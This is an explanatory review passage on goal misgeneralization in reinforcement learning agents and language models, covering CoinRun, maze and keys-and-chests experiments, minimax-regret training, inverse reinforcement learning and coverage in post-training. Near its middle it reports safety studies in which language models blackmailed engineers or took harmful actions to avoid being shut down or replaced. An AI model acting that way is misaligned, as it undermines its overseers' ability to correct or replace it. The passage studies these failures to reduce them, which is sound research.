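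*DIVE* (2026) compared the effects of data diversity and quantity in language models that use software tools. One experiment kept the number of training examples at 12,000 and drew their tools from one to four subject areas. Another used only research tasks with the same search and browsing tools, but increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The additional examples did not make up for the missing variety, and at larger scales they widened the gap on most out-of-distribution tests.

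Evidence from robotics is more mixed. *EgoVerse* (2026) varied the number of scenes and demonstrators at fixed amounts of data. On a clothes-folding task, more scenes helped most when data were scarce. The study measured how well a model predicted recorded movements, not whether a robot completed the task.

*MESA* (2026) added ten demonstrations from each of 736 more tasks, keeping computation fixed, and found no consistent improvement for two robot models. One model's success rate on a test of spatial generalization rose from 42.2% to 54.4%, but this result was isolated. The added tasks used the same verbs as the original training tasks with different objects, so they may not have varied the factors that the tests changed. Because computation was fixed, the models also trained less on each task.

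*RoboCasa365* (2026) found that pretraining on human demonstrations of 300 tasks worked better than pretraining on demonstrations of 50. Adding automatically generated demonstrations of 60 tasks to the human data made the results worse, much like the dilution in CLIP. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that controlled studies of robot learning are still rare and calls for experiments that vary quantity and diversity independently.

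It can also matter when in training the varied data is added. *Opportunities of Self Supervised Learning for GNSS* (2026) added varied data to pretraining, fine-tuning or both for a model that corrects satellite positioning. Varied pretraining data helped most under slight shifts. Under severe shifts it made almost no difference, and varied fine-tuning data gave the largest improvement. The study's explanation is that the part of the model that makes the final prediction can't learn to use varied features from a narrow set of labeled examples. If the same is true for the park service's model, pretraining on unlabeled night photos may not be enough, and the service may also need to label some of them.

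## Do more varied training environments stop agents from learning the wrong goal?

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings at each step and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to earn more reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Many experiments use simple video games that generate a new layout, called a level, for each episode, so researchers can produce as much training data as they want and control exactly how it varies.

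In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may lose its competence and get stuck or move at random. It may also stay competent but pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines this as earning low reward in a new environment while still acting capably and appearing to optimize a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal there, because otherwise the failure is one of competence.

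Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing how well two explanations predict the agent's path. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They tried this on scripted paths through a grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location was about eight million times as probable under the goal-seeking explanation as under the fixed rule. When a path consisted mostly of random moves, it was about 20 times as probable under the fixed rule as under the goal-seeking explanation.

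A proxy goal is the counterpart of a spurious feature. Pursuing it earns the same or nearly the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, but much less after the distribution shift. For example, if the reward is always in the same place during training, an agent can succeed by going there.

### More levels with the same tie

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. When they placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

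The training levels were varied enough to teach the agents to handle new layouts. But in every level, going to the coin and going to the right end required the same moves and earned the same reward, so training on more levels of this kind would not have favored one goal over the other.

An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it on the way. The 2023 replication *CoinRun* used a baseline agent to estimate how often this happens. The baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent got it in 59.13%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

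Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels, and the agent still learned to go to the end of the level. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. They then trained a new agent on levels from the same pool, but with the coins spread over the last 20% of each level. This agent collected coins wherever they were.

Langosco and colleagues instead placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The two teams used different training algorithms and networks, so their results aren't a controlled comparison, but the other team did not get a similar reduction from using a thousand times as many levels.

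*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where pursuing the proxy goal can earn clearly less reward than pursuing the true goal. Levels with the coin away from the end are examples.

### Proxies that are harder to separate

A little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

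One possible reason is that an agent can combine the two goals. In CoinRun, an agent that heads right and takes any coin it sees passes through the whole level, so it finds the coin wherever it is. In a maze, an agent that heads for the corner and takes any cheese nearby will miss cheese in a distant branch.

The behavior of one of these agents fits this explanation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the corner. In about 5,000 test mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Its choice depended partly on its straight-line distance to the cheese, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

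A proxy can also mislead an agent even if it doesn't perfectly match the true goal in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

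Sometimes the training data are consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training on more mazes with yellow lines could not have taught the agent whether to follow color or shape.

Such ties are settled by the network's own tendencies, which can differ between experiments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Shape tended to matter more than color, the opposite of the preference for the yellow gem. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted, with 90% accuracy, which object in a new pair the agent would choose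 more often.

Most of Brown and Young's agents learned to pursue one object in the first stage of training and another in the second. Afterward, they often still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agents lost nothing by continuing to value the old one. Agents that had trained on more features pursued more kinds of objects. Training on varied goals in sequence can therefore add goals without removing any.

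The order of training also mattered. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the agent valued the second object's new feature much less. Similarly, in image classifiers, a spurious feature learned early weakens the training signal for a core feature.

### Longer episodes

Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld shows that whether an agent fails can depend on when situations arise during an episode. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, then collect apples once the monsters are gone.

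The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving. The second column shows how many episodes fit into 3 billion steps.

| Training episode length | Episodes in 3 billion steps | Behavior in 200-step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 120 million | Too many shields, too few apples |
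| 100 steps | 30 million | Almost the same as training on 200 steps |
| 200 steps | 15 million | Mostly ignores shields once the monsters are gone |

When the agents trained for the same number of steps, the one that failed had trained on the most episodes. But monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps of an episode, so it rarely encountered situations where shields were useless. The longer episodes included such situations because trained agents often destroyed all the monsters.

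The short episodes did contain some information about the true goal, since the agent received points for apples and never for shields. But a policy of always preferring shields still performed well over 25 steps, so training did little to discourage it. In tests, the agent's behavior fell between that policy and the intended one.

These experiments suggest that variety helps when it produces situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and when those situations affect the reward enough for training to favor the right goal. Other kinds of variety can make the agent more capable without making training favor the right goal over the wrong one.

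Designers often won't know which situations to add to training. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurant tables instead of arranging meetings wherever the user prefers. It may keep booking restaurants during the pandemic. Training on more conversations from before the pandemic would not reveal the mistake.

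### Perceiving a goal without pursuing it

Richer features can help a classifier because a new last layer can use information that the old one didn't. An agent may also perceive the right object without consistently pursuing it. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the maze network tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

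Changing one number in one of these channels was often enough to send the agent toward a place the researchers had chosen, though this was harder for places far from its usual route to the corner. So the network located the cheese and used that information, but the agent still went to the corner in some mazes.

Parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, and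 in training both usually led to the coin.

Pretrained perception might help by making the coin easier to recognize, since Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor goals that are easier to learn. But it could make the wall easier to recognize too. None of these experiments compared agents with and without pretrained perception, so they don't show which effect would be larger. A pretrained agent would still need some reason to prefer the coin when both goals earn the same reward.

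Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that greater competence can even make the outcome worse. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and one that predicts the reward. Improving the first makes the agent more competent, but if the second is systematically wrong, the agent will plan more effectively toward the wrong goal.

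In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, even though its observations included the negative rewards it was receiving, and scored far below an agent moving at random. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners. Following a partner would then no longer reliably lead the agent to visit the spheres in the correct order.

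### Language-model agents

The examples in a language model's prompt can also fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for any unknown values. The expressions varied, but each had exactly two unknowns, so every example was consistent with always asking at least one question. Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?"

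A pretrained agent can also bring unhelpful tendencies to a task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to navigate a grid containing a key that opened nothing. The model reached its destination in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Unlike in the keys and chests experiment, the researchers had not trained the model on the task. Its tendency to move toward the key may have come from pretraining, or from the prompt, which explained what keys were for.

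In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic varied the environments used in safety training to reduce harmful actions in fictional tests, such as a model blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training environments but kept the users' requests the same. Harmful behavior in the tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for those requests.

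This is consistent with the results from games. If training doesn't include tools, a model that behaves well only in ordinary chats earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. But Kutasov and colleagues favor the explanation that the model reverted to habits from pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. The problem would then be gaps in the safety training more than a wrong goal learned from the reward.

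They also found more efficient remedies than adding data that resembled the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced the rate of harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times as large that closely copied the test scenarios, and it led to better behavior in a broader assessment.

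When two goals fit the fine-tuning data equally well, data added before fine-tuning can influence which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a language model on identical statements of preference about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. This resembles the theorem on logistic regression, in which pretraining determines whatever the task's data leave undetermined.

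Li and colleagues then used documents about how a model should respond when it might be replaced. In tests where a model could take harmful actions to prevent its replacement, training on these documents before fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, gave rates of 48% and 14%. For the second model, the advantage of using the documents almost disappeared when the researchers used many more examples with reasoning.

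## How often must training show the cases that tell two goals apart?

Moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but agents in mazes needed more variation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed a theory in which the required share of levels that distinguish the two goals depends on how close training comes to the best possible reward and on how the training method chooses levels.

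### How a proxy goal can pass training

In the paper's model, a level is one complete layout of the environment, and a goal is a reward function. A policy's return in a level is its total reward there, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its regret is the best possible return in that level minus its own return.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret of more than some amount C under the true goal. Other policies that pursue the proxy may have less regret, for example because they happen to reach the cheese on the way to the corner. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

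Suppose α is 0.1%, β is 90% and C is 0.8, and training can end with any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on 99.9% of the training levels. Even if it earns nothing on the rest, its average loss is at most 0.001, so training can end with this policy. In deployment it can lose more than 0.8 on 90% of the levels, for an average loss of more than 0.72.

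The first theorem generalizes this argument. Let ε be the training tolerance, which is 0.01 in the example. If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy and falls short of the best return by more than βC.

The table extends the example to other values of α, for a policy that loses 0.8 in every distinguishing level. The last column is the worst case over all policies that pass training, assuming that each type of level looks the same in training and deployment and only their shares change.

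| Distinguishing share of training | Training loss of the proxy policy | Does it pass? | Largest deployment loss of any policy that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.008 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.016 | No | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.08 | No | 0.09 |

In the last two rows, the largest loss is ε multiplied by β/α, the density ratio from the coverage account. So no single share of distinguishing levels is always enough. If a training run gets ten times closer to the best return, a tenth as many distinguishing levels is enough to keep the largest loss the same.

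The theorem proves only that training can end with the network pursuing the proxy. Whether it does also depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

### Training on the worst levels

A training method can search for levels where the current policy has high regret, instead of sampling levels from a fixed distribution. If an agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so the method supplies more of these levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Ideally, the method would find the policy with the lowest expected regret on its own worst distribution of levels, an objective called minimax expected regret.

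The second theorem shows that a policy within 0.01 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in deployment, whatever α and β are. In the model, the policy sees the whole level and can respond differently to each one, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within 0.01 of it has a regret of at most 0.01 on its worst distribution. Its regret in deployment can't be higher than that, provided all the deployment levels were available to the search. If the search finds only distributions whose regret is within η of the worst, the limit rises to 0.01 + η.

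The two theorems use the same tolerance, but the second applies it to the worst case, which is much stricter. A policy can come within 0.01 of the best return on average and still fail completely on one level in a hundred, but a worst-case regret of 0.01 rules out such failures. Any method that guarantees a deployment loss of at most ε under every possible distribution of levels must meet this stricter requirement, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that only policies within ε of the minimax optimum have that guarantee.

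The search has to look for high regret rather than low return. A search for low return favors impossible levels, such as mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These levels have zero regret, since no policy could do better on them. When the researchers searched for low return, the agents learned almost nothing, and impossible levels made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training distributions. By comparison, about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner are impossible.

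### Three games with cheese, keys and chests

The researchers tested both approaches in small mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The standard method, domain randomization, draws every training level from the fixed mixture. The table shows roughly what share was required for agents trained with this method to pursue the true goal in distinguishing levels.

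| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing ones they went to the corner, went to the dish or collected too many keys.

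Regret-based environment design approximates the minimax ideal. One version, prioritized level replay, samples levels from the same mixture, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could make near-copies of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

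Both versions need to know the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever earned there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum with a search algorithm, which is feasible only in games this simple. (In keys and chests it meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collection per level.)

In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. These methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the mixture.

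The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, because they also have to test levels without training on them. But giving domain randomization more training time did not fully close the gap. In the dish game, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

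The dish game also shows how much the ease of learning a goal matters. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they encoded each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. More copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The share of distinguishing levels needed therefore depends partly on how the agent perceives its surroundings.

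### Where the search for regret fails

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate a level's best possible return from the agent's past returns. Levels that tell the two goals apart have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to stumble on a high return there. When its best past return is low, these levels seem to offer little room for improvement. ACCEL therefore filled its store with other levels, and copying levels made the error worse.

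All the methods also failed when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even if the mixture contained no distinguishing levels. Some agents in the corner game still failed at particular cheese positions. Real methods can therefore fall well short of the worst-case guarantee, even when average performance looks good.

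The theory also makes three assumptions that may not hold outside such games. The first is that developers can generate distinguishing levels, even if they don't know in advance which levels those are. A maze simulator can put the cheese anywhere, but a simulator built before the pandemic might have had no way to represent a reason to avoid restaurants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other methods may be needed when no distinguishing levels are available, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

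The second assumption is that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the two goals. The designers are least likely to have checked it there, because these levels are unusual. Suppose the mouse is mistakenly rewarded for going to the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high measured regret in those levels, so the search would supply more of them and train the mouse to pursue the proxy.

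The third is that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Imagine two levels that look identical, with cheese behind the left door in one and behind the right door in the other, and the agent can choose only once. The best it can do is guess, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5. Minimax training then gives it no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other level, and the guaranteed limit on deployment loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. A refined objective can address this by then reducing regret in the remaining levels.

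### Working out a goal from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, faces the same ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square, x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, slightly less. Both explanations fit its behavior in this maze. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it also values y. In another maze, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how much it values each.

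Some ambiguity always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no choices in any environment. But Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design the environments freely can determine everything else about the rewards. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε).

Their method first finds the agent's most valued state by offering it choices between pairs of states. Each environment tests many pairs and eliminates half the remaining candidates. A similar procedure finds the least valued state. For each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds after each choice halves the range in which the state's value could lie. With 100 states, the method takes about 7 environments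 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to measure the others to within 1%.

Experimenters usually can't design any environment they like. When they are limited to a set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. This resembles the search for high regret, since both methods look for environments where the candidate goals lead to different behavior.

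Two environments can be enough if the agent's behavior reveals more than its favorite action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but take every action sometimes. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, this reward function produces exactly the observed behavior:

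reward(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · average of v over the possible next states

Here λ measures how randomly the agent acts, and γ measures how much it values the future. The function v is the total reward the agent expects from each state onward, and behavior in one environment does not constrain it. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 numbers. The observed action probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so they provide only 300 independent numbers and leave 100 undetermined.

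A second environment with the same rewards but different dynamics gives a second expression for each of the 400 rewards. Setting the two expressions for each reward equal gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, one value per state in each environment. If the environments differ in the right ways, the equations determine the reward function up to an added constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into an easy check on the rank of a matrix. In a 100-square grid, two environments that differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray (20% or 40% of the time) were enough to recover the rewards.

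They also proved that no number of environments is enough if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather often does. Suppose an agent receives a bonus whenever the wind blows from the north. It can't influence the wind, so the bonus never affects its choices, and no experiment can reveal it. But an observer can predict the agent's behavior without knowing about the bonus. In a grid with wind, a reward function inferred from observing four agents under different wind patterns was wrong in places but still produced optimal behavior under new patterns. Uncertainty about the goal matters for generalization only if the remaining candidates lead to different behavior in deployment.

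These results help explain why an agent learned less about its goal from 100,000 CoinRun levels than an observer can learn about an agent's goal from a few well-chosen mazes. They don't show how often training must include the informative environments. An observer needs to see an optimal agent only once in each environment, however unusual, but a training method first has to make the agent optimal there. If a level is rare, a mistake in it may lower the average reward too little for training to correct it.

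### Behavior that never occurs

Even if levels that tell the two goals apart are common, they won't help if the agent never tries the right behavior in them. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns reward, so the behavior has to occur first. For language models, pretraining largely determines which responses are likely enough to occur.

*The Coverage Principle* measures this with a coverage profile. For a chosen number N, it is the share of responses in the pretraining distribution that the model makes at least N times too rare:

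coverage profile at N = P[ p_data(response | prompt) / p_model(response | prompt) ≥ N ]

Lower values are better. If the pretraining data contain good responses often enough, a low value at N means about N attempts will usually produce one.

Pretraining instead minimizes the average logarithm of the same ratio, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. An average can improve while the rare cases get worse. For example, suppose model A makes every response in the data 10 times too rare and gives the lost probability to nonsense. Model B gives 99% of responses the right probability but makes the other 1% a million times too rare.

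| | Average log ratio | Coverage profile at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.30 | 0% |
| Model B | 0.14 | 1% |

Model B has a much lower pretraining loss, but if a later task rewards responses that are among the 1%, model A will produce them 100,000 times as often. In the paper's experiments with a graph-reasoning task, the average improved throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse.

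The paper's proofs about further training apply to Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, it says only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding only complete success. A model that was first shown the correct derivation of an answer soon reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely produced the full chain of reasoning.

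Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a more precise threshold in small language models trained on a puzzle game. The models attempted each problem several times, and the researchers calculated the expected number of these groups of attempts that would include a success using a rare correct action. When that number was about 35, a model had an even chance of learning the action. In each training run, the model learned it everywhere or not at all. The threshold held for groups of 4 to 256 attempts but changed with model size and training settings.

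For example, if an action succeeds in 1% of attempts and each group has eight attempts, about 7.7% of groups include a success, so even odds require about 450 groups. If the action succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, even odds require about 4,400 groups. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that coverage can also change during training, because the attempts come from the model being trained, not the original one. A response that was likely enough at the start may become too rare before the model has learned from it.

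*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, improving much on the pretrained model by rewarding only final outcomes can take exponentially many attempts. This limits which behaviors training can reach, but it doesn't determine which goal the model learns when several goals produce behavior already within reach. If the cheese is in the top left corner, a mouse that often goes there will often succeed, and each success strengthens "go to the corner" as much as "go to the cheese."

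To learn the right goal, an agent must train in situations where the goals disagree and sometimes act on the right one there. ACCEL failed in keys and chests for a similar reason, because high returns were rare in exactly the levels that mattered. If the threshold of 35 also applied to goals, which the puzzle experiments didn't test, the two rates would multiply. With distinguishing problems making up 0.1% of training and the right behavior succeeding in 0.1% of attempts at them, even odds of learning the right goal would require about 4.4 million groups of eight attempts, instead of the 4,400 needed if every problem distinguished the goals.
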